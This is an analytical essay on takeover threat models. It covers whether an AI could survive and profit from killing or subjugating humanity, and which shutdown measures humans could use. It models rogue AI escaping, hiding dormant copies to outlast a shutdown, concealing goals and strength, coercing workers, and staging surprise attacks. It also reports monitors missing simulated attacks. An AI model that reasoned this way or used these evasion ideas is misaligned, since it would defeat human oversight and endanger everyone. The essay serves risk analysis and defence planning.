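Another objection is that the AI could enslave the skilled workers, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their skills. Heninger thinks it would be harder to win over everyone relevant around the world than a small group of the AI's choosing. That may overstate the difficulty, because these people already cooperate for wages, and an AI that controlled their employers or governments might not have to persuade most of them. Heninger's conclusion still stands, though, because the AI would be keeping skilled workers alive instead of killing everyone.

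His argument doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. As for AIs that do want to survive, a reader commented that the essay never takes the position of an AI trying to solve these problems, so it misses obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need a world fit for humans for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

### Surviving on solar panels and salvage

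People who think an AI could outlive humanity have tried to show how it could do so from a very small start. In their scenario, everyone has died, but an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on a chip connected to a solar panel, and it remotely operates two robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can make another copy of itself. The robots can also repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts.

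This AI would keep running after the grid collapsed because it would use solar panels, which can work for 30 years. Many household solar systems switch off when the grid goes down, but a competent electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and some rewiring. There are usable GPUs in ordinary homes and far more in abandoned data centres, and the AI would keep them cool and free of dust if it couldn't replace them. Its robots could be crude. Students have built fingerless, remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

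The AI would still need to make chips eventually, but it could take its time, and it might not need to rebuild today's industry. Human manufacturers have optimised chip-making for cost. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are extraordinarily hard to build. Electron-beam machines are far simpler and can draw finer details, but they are too slow for a company to mass-produce chips with them profitably. An AI with no customers or competitors might fill square kilometres of warehouse with them anyway.

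This is a good answer to the claim that the AI would die within weeks, but it assumes that an AI of human ability can fit on one salvaged chip. The first systems able to threaten humanity may instead need whole data centres, which would lose power with the grid. The simpler machines would also need pumps, electronics and very pure silicon, and building millions of them would require a large industry. Even if the AI could start on solar power, rebuilding could still be slow and difficult.

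Even if it survived, an AI that went from running in the world's data centres to relying on some solar panels and a pair of clumsy robots would have lost nearly everything, at least for a long time. The war may then be a Pyrrhic victory for the AI rather than mutual destruction, depending on how patient the AI is and how likely it is to break down before it recovers.

### Whether rebuilding would outrun decay

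Suppose half the AI's chips fail every three years. Without replacements, about a tenth would be left after ten years and a hundredth after twenty. To keep its stock steady, the AI would have to replace about 21 percent of its chips each year. If it can make more than that, it will grow even after a bad start, but if it makes less, it will die out unless it raises production in time.

The AI would also have a deadline for restarting chip production. If it started with 100 million chips and needed at least a million to run its robots and do this work, it would have about 20 years. The longer it waited, the less computing power it would have left for the work, so it might not be able to recover from a slow start.

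Some widely repeated estimates of how long AI chips last are even worse than losing half every three years. Tom's Hardware reported a claim by an unnamed Google architect that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, and Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives the same range for their useful life. Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the architect's claim to a post by an anonymous investor, who was apparently quoting an interview from a service that pays industry insiders to answer questions. Goedecke also points to evidence that the chips last longer. Google has said that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

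The short estimates also mix wear with obsolescence. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis in which an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, earned $36,000 in its second year but was losing more than $4,400 a year by its fourth, even though it still worked. An AI that had wiped out the chip industry would have no newer models to compete with and could run its old chips until they broke. Their power use might still be a problem, since older chips do less work with the same electricity.

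The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer. Its data cover nearly seven years, from 2012 to 2019, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of these GPUs and counts 1,127 first failures of one major type and 3,093 of another, so about 22 percent failed. If half of the working GPUs had failed every three years, about 80 percent would have failed over the whole period. The comparison is rough because Titan's operators replaced some GPUs before they failed. GPUs at the top of each cabinet, where the air was warmer, failed sooner.

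Newer chips may wear out faster. Tom's Hardware estimated a failure rate of about 9 percent a year from the Llama 3 interruptions. This could be too high, since an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip, but the chips were also fairly new and might fail more often with age.

However, the AI needs whole computers, which break more often than the chips inside them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. The next table shows what would remain if each rate stayed constant and nobody repaired or replaced anything.

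| Failure rate | Left after ten years | Time until 1 percent is left |
|---|---|---|
| Half every three years (the example) | 10% | 20 years |
| 9 percent a year (Tom's Hardware) | 39% | 49 years |
| 2 percent a month (IBM's lower figure) | 9% | 19 years |
| 5 percent a month (IBM's higher figure) | 0.2% | 7.5 years |

An estimate that half the chips fail every three years looks too pessimistic for well-run data centres, but about right, or even optimistic, for machines that nobody repairs. Much of the difference depends on whether the AI has robots that can move good chips from broken servers to working ones. This is far easier than making chips, and it could give the AI decades more to learn how to make them.

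### Robots rather than nanotechnology

Accounts of AI killing everyone at once often rely on nanotechnology, tiny machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. Such machines could spread unnoticed, kill quickly, and then supply the AI with power and computing without human workers. People who doubt that nanotechnology is possible tend to dismiss the whole danger.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that the AI needs an economy of robots. In his scenario, set in a world without nanotechnology or vastly superhuman intelligence, an AI takes over one country through human puppets and builds robots there, including humanoid ones to operate machines designed for people. It then attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. Without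 robots, Turchin says, an AI could still kill everybody and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people.

Robots would be much harder to hide than nanotechnology. Turchin says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world's, and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack while that economy was being built. He considers chip factories the main difficulty but suggests that construction might take around a year.

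A year seems very optimistic. In the debate with Cotra, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from one robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. He doesn't think that first robot exists yet. Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. If factories made 10,000 in the first year and doubled their output each year, they would have made about 20 million after eleven years. Cotra guesses that AI now needs a similar number of people, in the tens of millions, though a robot might do more or less work than a person.

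The humanoid robots available today aren't very useful, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars, so better AI could quickly make better use of the bodies. Lee puts more weight on the bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would have to keep going back to the factory. Lee thinks crude hands might be good enough if the robots were cheap and reliable, and suggests redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs.

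### How soon AI could do without people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. The population must have the physical infrastructure to do this, so an AI that knew how to run a power station but had no robots in one would not qualify. She thinks a self-sufficient population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036.

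Lee gives less than a 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He bases this largely on watching robots spread more slowly than people expected. About six years ago he reported on small delivery robots that already worked well at an American university and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

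They disagree partly about whether machines will take over the last few percent of the work. Lee expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. In that case, output could rise enormously while people remained essential. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the leftover tasks, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation at around the same time. She also thinks very intelligent systems might do without robots by directing laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that something like this might work but thinks it could take decades.

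Lee would shorten his forecast if humanoid robots became cheap, repairable and numerous within a few years. Cotra would lengthen hers if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines took over little more of the work of producing chips and power. Data centre software that handles nearly all failures by itself is weak evidence for Cotra's view, because it automates the diagnosis and leaves the repair to people, as Lee predicts.

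### When victory would stop being Pyrrhic

Self-sufficiency would let an AI survive killing everyone, but it wouldn't make the killing worthwhile. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that help distinguish survival from gain. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines can produce at least something without humans. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow it down more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed it up. The relevant industry here is the one that produces AI, from power plants to chips and the tools that make them.

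If an AI below adequacy killed everyone, it would be destroyed too once its stock of machines ran down. An AI just above adequacy would survive, but with very little. Suppose that removing humans cut output by 95 percent. Even if the AI was certain to win and the fighting damaged nothing, it would keep only a twentieth of what the two sides had before, so it would do better under peace unless it expected its share there to be even smaller. An AI at supremacy would lose nothing from the absence of people, so only damage from the fighting could make its victory Pyrrhic.

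Parity compares the loss from removing AI systems with the loss from removing people, but it doesn't measure how large either loss is. Removing the AI systems might reduce an industry's output by 95 percent, and removing the people might reduce it by 90 percent. An AI deciding whether to kill everyone would need to know the second figure.

The AI would also need to know how fast it could recover. If output fell by 95 percent and then doubled every year, it would return to its old level in a little over four years. If it grew by 5 percent a year, that would take about 61 years. An AI with goals that stretch over centuries might accept either, provided it was confident of surviving that long. But if it had only just reached adequacy, a single missing skill or unexpected shortage could be fatal, with no humans left to help. Cotra notes that people won't easily be able to tell when AI research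 first reaches adequacy, because nobody would bother to hand the work over to machines that could barely do it. The same seems true of production, so the AI would also have to guess whether it could manage without people.

An AI that still needs people would do better to take power and keep them working than to kill them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could take over the world and stay in control while depending on humans for important physical tasks. It might not need many experts. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the big decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

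Such an AI would avoid most of the loss of human labour that makes extermination so damaging to it. On Heninger's argument, humans therefore have some protection against being killed but very little against being ruled, and the protection weakens as AI needs fewer of them. This is why the number of people an AI needs matters so much to Cotra. Running the world with tens of millions of unwilling workers would be a huge undertaking, and they could strike or sabotage the machines. An AI that needed only thousands or hundreds of people could rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had chosen to join it.

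## What humans could destroy in return, and what it would cost them

Humans lived without computers for almost all of their history, so in principle they could beat an AI by destroying the machines it runs on. But people today depend on many of the same machines, and on the electricity and networks that serve them. If humans had to destroy all of this to stop an AI, their victory could be Pyrrhic too.

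Whether a human victory was Pyrrhic would depend on what the AI would otherwise have done. A victory that killed billions of people would still be worth winning if the AI would have killed everyone, but perhaps not if it would have left most people alive and fairly comfortable. Whoever ordered the destruction would probably have to decide without knowing which outcome they were preventing.

### When switching it off is cheap

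An AI is easiest to stop while it is still running on machines that people know about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an off switch works only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, reach the equipment involved, and stop the activity without creating a greater hazard. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it technically fairly simple to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers.

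Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes by how much damage they do. The mildest disrupts at most a single data centre. The next interrupts networks, groups of data centres or robots. The most severe shuts down power and production over wide areas, which he expects would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Companies are mostly building tools for the mildest class. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single AI agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Such a tool does bystanders almost no harm, but someone has to notice the problem first. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every trial and caught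 only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results may not show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

Shutting down an AI could harm people who had come to rely on it, even if they knew which machines it ran on. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that shutting down an AI that helps run power grids, communications and finance might disrupt civilisation. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that addressed a milder version of this problem, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to build a way to shut their models down fully and to consider whether using it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

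### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction scenarios, examines what humans could do if an AI had already escaped. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it threatens an imminent catastrophe. He considers three responses that the United States could in principle carry out quickly, alone and with global reach: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that fights the rogue one. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. He excludes physical attacks on power or computing facilities because they would be hard to extend to the whole world.

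The table compares his three options with the two he leaves out.

| Option | What the AI would lose | What might survive | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to computing | Electricity for its chips | Machines with their own power, stored copies | Little if limited to one site; water, refrigeration and medical care if the whole grid goes |
| Destroying data centres | Most hardware able to run large models | Copies on personal computers or at hidden sites | Online services that banks, hospitals and governments use |
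| Shutting down networks | Its means of spreading and coordinating | Copies already in place, private and satellite links | Payments, deliveries, emergency services |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unprotected electronics, parts of the grid | Shielded machines, backups | Power and communications across whole regions |
| Specialised AI | Copies, or computing time | Copies that evade or defeat it | Possibly control of the new AI as well |

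Nuclear weapons that explode high above the Earth produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a large area. Vermeer thinks this may not be a viable option. Nobody can predict the damage without trying it, and ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, perhaps especially the large ones that house AI chips. The pulse could therefore spare many of the AI's chips while crippling the electricity grid. The AI would lose power wherever it relied on that grid, but so would everyone trying to fight it. If the AI then recovered from backups or had shielded robots, humans would have destroyed the equipment they needed to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack on them.

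A global internet shutdown would do less permanent damage, but Vermeer doubts it would be complete. The internet has many alternative routes and no central off switch, so organisations in many countries would have to cooperate. Some of the systems that direct traffic exist mainly for human convenience, and a clever AI might manage without them. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet to organise the search.

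Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work, though still speculative. One type would multiply and use up the computing time that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down and delete the rogue AI's copies. Humans could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to run on machines it had broken into. But to win, the hunter might need as much independence as its target, and humans could then lose control of it too.

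Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, starting with specialised hunter AI and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the later measures could undo the earlier ones. Destroying data centres would also destroy the hunter AI's main advantage, and shutting down networks could stop it from reaching its targets.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. This preliminary judgement is about actions one country could take at short notice, so it doesn't show that a response prepared by many countries in advance would fail. He thinks such preparation could create other options.

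### Copies that survive

Humans might win without deleting every copy of an AI. Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity relies on hundreds of millions of copies working at once, which would need a great deal of hardware. If humans destroyed most large data centres, a few copies might survive on home computers but run too slowly to fight a war. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI may survive the first stage of a response, as long as it can no longer operate freely.

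Restoring infrastructure after a shutdown would be dangerous. An AI that expected the shutdown could hide dormant copies on ordinary devices, ready to restart when the networks came back, and by then it would have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that people should remove the threat completely before they relax any restrictions.

He says that leaving some of the restrictions in place indefinitely would almost certainly do this. People could restore electricity, for example, but keep everything disconnected until they had replaced the networks and computers. He thinks it unlikely that anyone would choose this unless the damage from the AI was already close to existential. It would also make the human victory look much more Pyrrhic, because the losses would continue for years after the fighting stopped.

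### What blackouts and network shutdowns cost

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives some idea of what a short loss of power does to a modern society. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha, 2025) reports that it affected 60 million people and that engineers took between six and 24 hours to restore power. All trains and metros stopped, traffic lights went out and airlines cancelled most flights. Esade's *Are we prepared for the next blackout in Spain?* reports deaths from generator fumes, candle fires and home ventilators that stopped working.

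Officials linked eight deaths directly to the blackout, but the true number may be much higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares recorded deaths with the number expected without the blackout. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the following two, with a 95 percent interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given a similar estimate of 147, though its interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

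Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that the blackout hastened their deaths by only a few days. The weather was also mild. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11 percent over three days, compared with 2.4 percent in Spain.

New York fared worse in August 2003, when a blackout covered the whole city. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites an estimate of about 90 extra deaths, an increase of 28 percent. Researchers suspected that stair climbing, longer waits for ambulances and closed pharmacies had harmed people. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* adds that the blackout disrupted refrigeration and the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings of more than six floors.

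The Texas blackouts of February 2021 came during a severe winter storm. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) reports a survey in which 69 percent of Texans said they had lost power and about 49 percent had problems with their water supply. The storm contributed to at least 210 deaths. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gas wells and processing plants that lost electricity could send less gas to power stations, which reduced the electricity supply further. Anyone who shut down a grid to stop an AI might have similar trouble restarting it.

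| Event | Estimated cost | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | At most €0.8 billion | Spain's economy minister |
| Spain, 2025 | €1.6 billion | A Spanish business association |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | €2.25–4.5 billion | The bank RBC |
| Texas, 2021 | $80–130 billion | Early estimates for the freeze and outage together |

Esade reports the two Spanish estimates, and EPRINC (2025), an American energy research group, cites the one from RBC. The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, so the cost of even a blackout that lasted less than a day is hard to estimate. For Texas, *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* calculates indirect losses of $84 million or $4.5 billion from the same measure of lost electricity, depending on the economic model.

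The cost of a network shutdown is even harder to estimate, because no modern country has lost its internet during a global shutdown. In 2016, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, or about $140 million a day for a country of 60 million. The figure is old and covers a temporary shutdown in one country while the rest of the world keeps working. Gruetzemacher expects that a disruption lasting days could cause severe shortages, or even a collapse of supply chains, because the companies that move goods rely so heavily on digital systems.

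None of these figures can simply be scaled up. If the whole world had a blackout like Spain's and people died at the same rate, about 28,000 would die. But a month-long blackout would do far more than thirty times the first day's harm. On the first day, people still have food at home and fuel in their cars, and help can come from places that have power. After a month of a global blackout, most people would have run out of supplies and have no one able to send more.

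### How many people could a damaged world feed?

Humanity could recover from losing its computers more easily than an AI could recover from losing its chips. People can grow food, have children and teach one another without a semiconductor industry, and they could eventually rebuild one. But a very large share of the people now living could die even if the species survived.

In 1950, when there were hardly any computers, the world had about 2.5 billion people. It now has more than eight billion, and many of them live in cities that depend on constant deliveries of food and fuel and on pumped water. Farmers have better crops than they had in 1950, and much of what they know doesn't depend on a computer, so losing the computers wouldn't necessarily kill the more than five billion people added since then. But farmers would have to reorganise the food system before stocks ran out, without the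 communications they now use.

Nuclear winter is a useful upper end for this kind of self-inflicted harm. It could follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. An electromagnetic pulse attack would not cause it directly, since the weapons would explode far above any city, but another country might respond with ordinary nuclear strikes.

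In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than two billion. Most would starve rather than die in the explosions. The larger figure assumes that fires lift 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and that countries stop trading food.

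Critics dispute how much soot would rise that high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found a much smaller effect on the climate, because most of the soot stayed lower, where rain could remove it. Researchers who defend the higher estimates replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to represent a dense city. The death toll would also depend on whether survivors could share food, feed crops to people instead of livestock and find new sources of food.

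Some people would probably survive even a nuclear winter, as Vermeer noted in Scientific American, but if several billion others starved, most people would call the victory Pyrrhic.

### Acting early or late

Humans would lose the least by stopping an AI before it has spread. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable system has escaped human control but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Shutting down a few sites may be enough during that period, but later people may have to disrupt everything the AI could be using, because they no longer know where it is.

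People can also tolerate more mistakes early on. If closing a data centre for a day costs $10 million, doing so is worthwhile, on average, when it has more than a 1 percent chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. OpenAI seems to have adopted similar reasoning. According to Axios, its staff must now pause an agent's activity after an alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

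A global shutdown would require much stronger evidence. Suppose it would kill 500 million people, and the AI would kill all eight billion if it is that dangerous and nobody stops it. A shutdown that was certain to work would save lives on average if the chance of such a threat was above about 6 percent. If the shutdown had only a one-in-five chance of working, the threat would have to be at least 25 percent likely. Vermeer's doubts about effectiveness therefore matter a great deal, because a shutdown that probably won't work is hard to justify even against a threat to everyone. These figures count only people alive now, and someone who cared about future generations would accept a lower threshold.

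Leaders would be tempted to wait for better evidence, and the AI could spread while they waited. In a RAND exercise, participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. An AI that made its attack look like the work of a hostile government could use up much of the time when a narrow response would still be enough.

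Some preparations would reduce the harm from acting late. Gruetzemacher recommends protecting food and medicine supplies and building spare capacity into the power system, so that people could survive a shutdown. He notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no government has acted on their findings.

Other preparations would let humans cut off an AI's computing power while hospitals and water pumps kept their electricity. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, for AI chips that stop working without valid authorisation. The institute says existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate to get it into all the most advanced chips. The technology would also do little about an AI that could already run on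 older chips.

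## Why costly wars are usually avoided, and when they are not

A war between AI and humanity could destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over. Wars between countries also do this, on a smaller scale, yet countries keep fighting them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. If both sides know they will lose something by fighting, they should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly the division the war would produce, and keep what it would have destroyed.

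Fearon, a political scientist, asks why rational leaders who consider all the losses a war would bring might still fight. He sets aside two common explanations for war, that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to AI and also assumes that both sides act rationally. He calls this a worst case because war could come even if each side played its best strategy.

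### The deals both sides prefer to war

Suppose the contested resources total 1, the AI side wins with probability p, and the war destroys a share d of the resources, whoever wins. The winner takes what is left, so on average the AI side gets p(1 − d) from fighting and humans get (1 − p)(1 − d).

Suppose the two sides agree instead that the AI side gets a share x. The AI side prefers this to war if x is greater than p(1 − d). Humans keep 1 − x, so they prefer the deal if 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d), which means that x must be less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, therefore runs

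from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Subtracting one end from the other gives d. The range is exactly as wide as the share the war would destroy, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting. If each side has an even chance and the war would destroy a fifth of everything, the AI side's share can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein's preprint gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what humans expect to get from a war, not the largest share they would give up to avoid one.)

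Changing p moves the range without narrowing it. If the AI side had a 90 percent chance of winning, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92. Humans would have to give up much more, but they would still do better than by fighting. So one side's greater strength does not explain a war. Baliga and Sjostrom similarly argue that the balance of power between states doesn't explain a war unless one also explains why the two sides didn't settle peacefully.

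The share of resources destroyed may depend on who wins. Suppose an AI that relies on human labour would destroy 95 percent of resources by winning, while a human victory would destroy 30 percent. If each side were equally likely to win, the AI could expect 2.5 percent of the original resources from war and humans could expect 35 percent. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful split that gave the AI between 2.5 and 65 percent. The AI's dependence on people would make it less likely to attack, but also easier to exploit, because it would accept little more than 2.5 percent to avoid war.

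Some disputes may not allow a compromise. Fearon accepts this as a logical possibility but finds it less convincing than his other explanations for war, because the sides can usually compensate each other on another issue or take turns. For instance, humans and an AI could divide computing time. Compensating an AI for being retrained to have different goals looks harder, because afterwards there might be no system left that wanted the compensation.

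### When both sides expect to win

The range above assumes that the two sides agree about p. Now let the AI side put its own chance of winning at a, and humans put theirs at h. The AI side will insist on at least a(1 − d) and humans on at least h(1 − d). They can't both get this if

(a + h)(1 − d) > 1.

Under mutual optimism, a and h add up to more than 1. A little optimism still leaves room for a deal, because war would destroy some of what the sides are fighting over. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a and h have to add up to more than 1.25 before a deal becomes impossible. If it would destroy half, they would have to add up to more than 2, which can't happen because neither probability can exceed 1. Even if both sides were certain of victory, they would then expect no more from war than from an equal split, and if war would destroy more than half, both would prefer the split.

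Goldstein expects some human leaders to treat their own victory as certain. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, those leaders would insist on 0.8 of it in any settlement, leaving 0.2 for the AI side. The AI side would then fight if it thought it had more than a one-in-four chance of winning, so it wouldn't have to be overconfident to choose war.

A war's destructiveness can deter both sides only if they foresee it. Suppose a war would destroy 60 percent of everything, but each side thinks it would destroy only 20 percent and rates its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Each then expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original total by fighting. Together they expect 1.12, more than there is to divide, so no deal satisfies both and they go to war. Each side chooses war because it expects to gain, but the winner ends up with 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would have had from an equal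 split, which makes its victory Pyrrhic.

Underestimating the damage isn't enough to prevent a deal. If the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1, what they expect to get from war can't add up to more than 1, even if both believe that war would destroy nothing. Someone must also be overconfident about winning, but only one side needs to get the damage wrong. If humans correctly expected a war to destroy 60 percent of what was at stake and put their chance of winning at 70 percent, they would settle for as little as 0.28 of the total. An AI side that expected to lose only 10 percent and put its chance at 90 percent would still want 0.81. Together they would want 1.09, which is more than there is to divide, so there would be no deal.

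An AI could easily underestimate the damage from a war, because it might not realise how much it depended on chip engineers' unwritten knowledge until it tried to run a factory without them. Humans could also underestimate the harm from shutting down networks.

### Hidden strength

Two sides that disagree about who would win could in principle compare what they know. Fearon argues that this may fail because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. An AI with hidden copies in many countries would want humans to know about them, so that humans would offer it a better deal. But an AI without hidden copies would want humans to believe it had them, so the claim alone would prove nothing. An AI that did have copies could prove it by revealing where they were, but then humans could destroy them.

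Humans may therefore find it rational to risk a war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and humans think the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. A strong AI would reject any share below 0.56, and a weak one any share below 0.16. Offering 0.56 guarantees peace and leaves humans with 0.44. If they offer 0.16, they keep 0.84 when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they get a war worth 0.24 to them. The low offer is worth 0.54 to humans on average, so they do better with it even though it has a 50 percent chance of starting a war.

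Humans in this example judge the odds correctly, so nobody is overconfident. The low offer is attractive because war would destroy fairly little. If war would destroy half of everything, the safe offer would leave humans with 0.65 and the low offer with 0.525 on average, so they would make the safe offer and avoid war.

Whether war breaks out in the example depends on a fact about the AI that humans cannot observe. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, people who knew that AI and humans had conflicting goals and hidden strengths could conclude that war was possible, but not whether it would happen.

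An AI that has hidden its goals as well as its strength faces a further difficulty, because to negotiate it would have to admit that it wanted something its owners did not. Suppose it has an even chance of winning by surprise and the war would destroy a fifth of everything, so that an attack is worth 0.4 to it. If opening talks let humans isolate it and cut its chance of winning to 10 percent, the bargaining range would run from 0.08 to 0.28. Every deal humans would then accept is worse for the AI than attacking without warning. An even split, worth 0.5 to each side, would be better for both than a surprise attack, but the AI can't propose it without risking isolation.

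### Preventive war

Goldstein expects AI systems' chance of winning to rise over time, so humans might attack while they are still likely to win. He notes that some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger, and he cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as another example.

A shift in power alone doesn't make war rational. As Fearon points out, the rising side wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more for later. But nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it.

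A simple example has two rounds, with resources worth 1 in each. The AI side's chance of winning a war is 0.1 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. If the sides fight in the first round, the war destroys a fraction d of both rounds' resources and the winner keeps the rest. Humans who fight in the first round can therefore expect resources worth 2 × 0.9 × (1 − d).

If humans wait, the AI side can give them at most everything in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round the AI side is strong and only has to leave humans what they could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × (1 − d). So peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 × (1 − d) to humans.

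| Share destroyed by war | What humans expect from fighting now | The most they can expect from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.08 | Fight |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.06 | Fight, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.05 | Wait |

Humans attack only if war would destroy less than about 41 percent of everything, and they do so even though the AI side has offered them all it has.

The example makes several assumptions:

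- Both sides know how the odds will change and value later resources as much as present ones.
- A first-round war destroys the same share of both rounds' resources.
- The AI side can't hand over more than the first round's total, for example by borrowing.
- Humans can't slow the AI side's growth without a war.
- The AI side gets the best possible terms in the second round.

Relaxing the assumption about second-round terms doesn't prevent the war when d is 0.2. Even with the most generous second-round deal the AI side would accept, worth 0.28 to humans, waiting would give humans only 1.28. A smaller shift in power would prevent the war, though. If the AI side's chance rose from 0.1 to only 0.3, waiting could be worth as much as 1.56 to humans.

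A binding promise would also prevent the war. If the AI side could guarantee humans three-quarters of the resources in each round, humans would get 1.5 instead of 1.44, and the AI side would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war. But Salib and Goldstein note that no court could enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue.

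A preventive war can be extremely destructive without ending in a Pyrrhic victory. When d is 0.4, the war destroys two-fifths of everything, but humans who fight and win still keep 1.2, which is more than peace would have given them. They would have done much better with a deal they could trust, but no such deal was available.

#### Sudden gains in power

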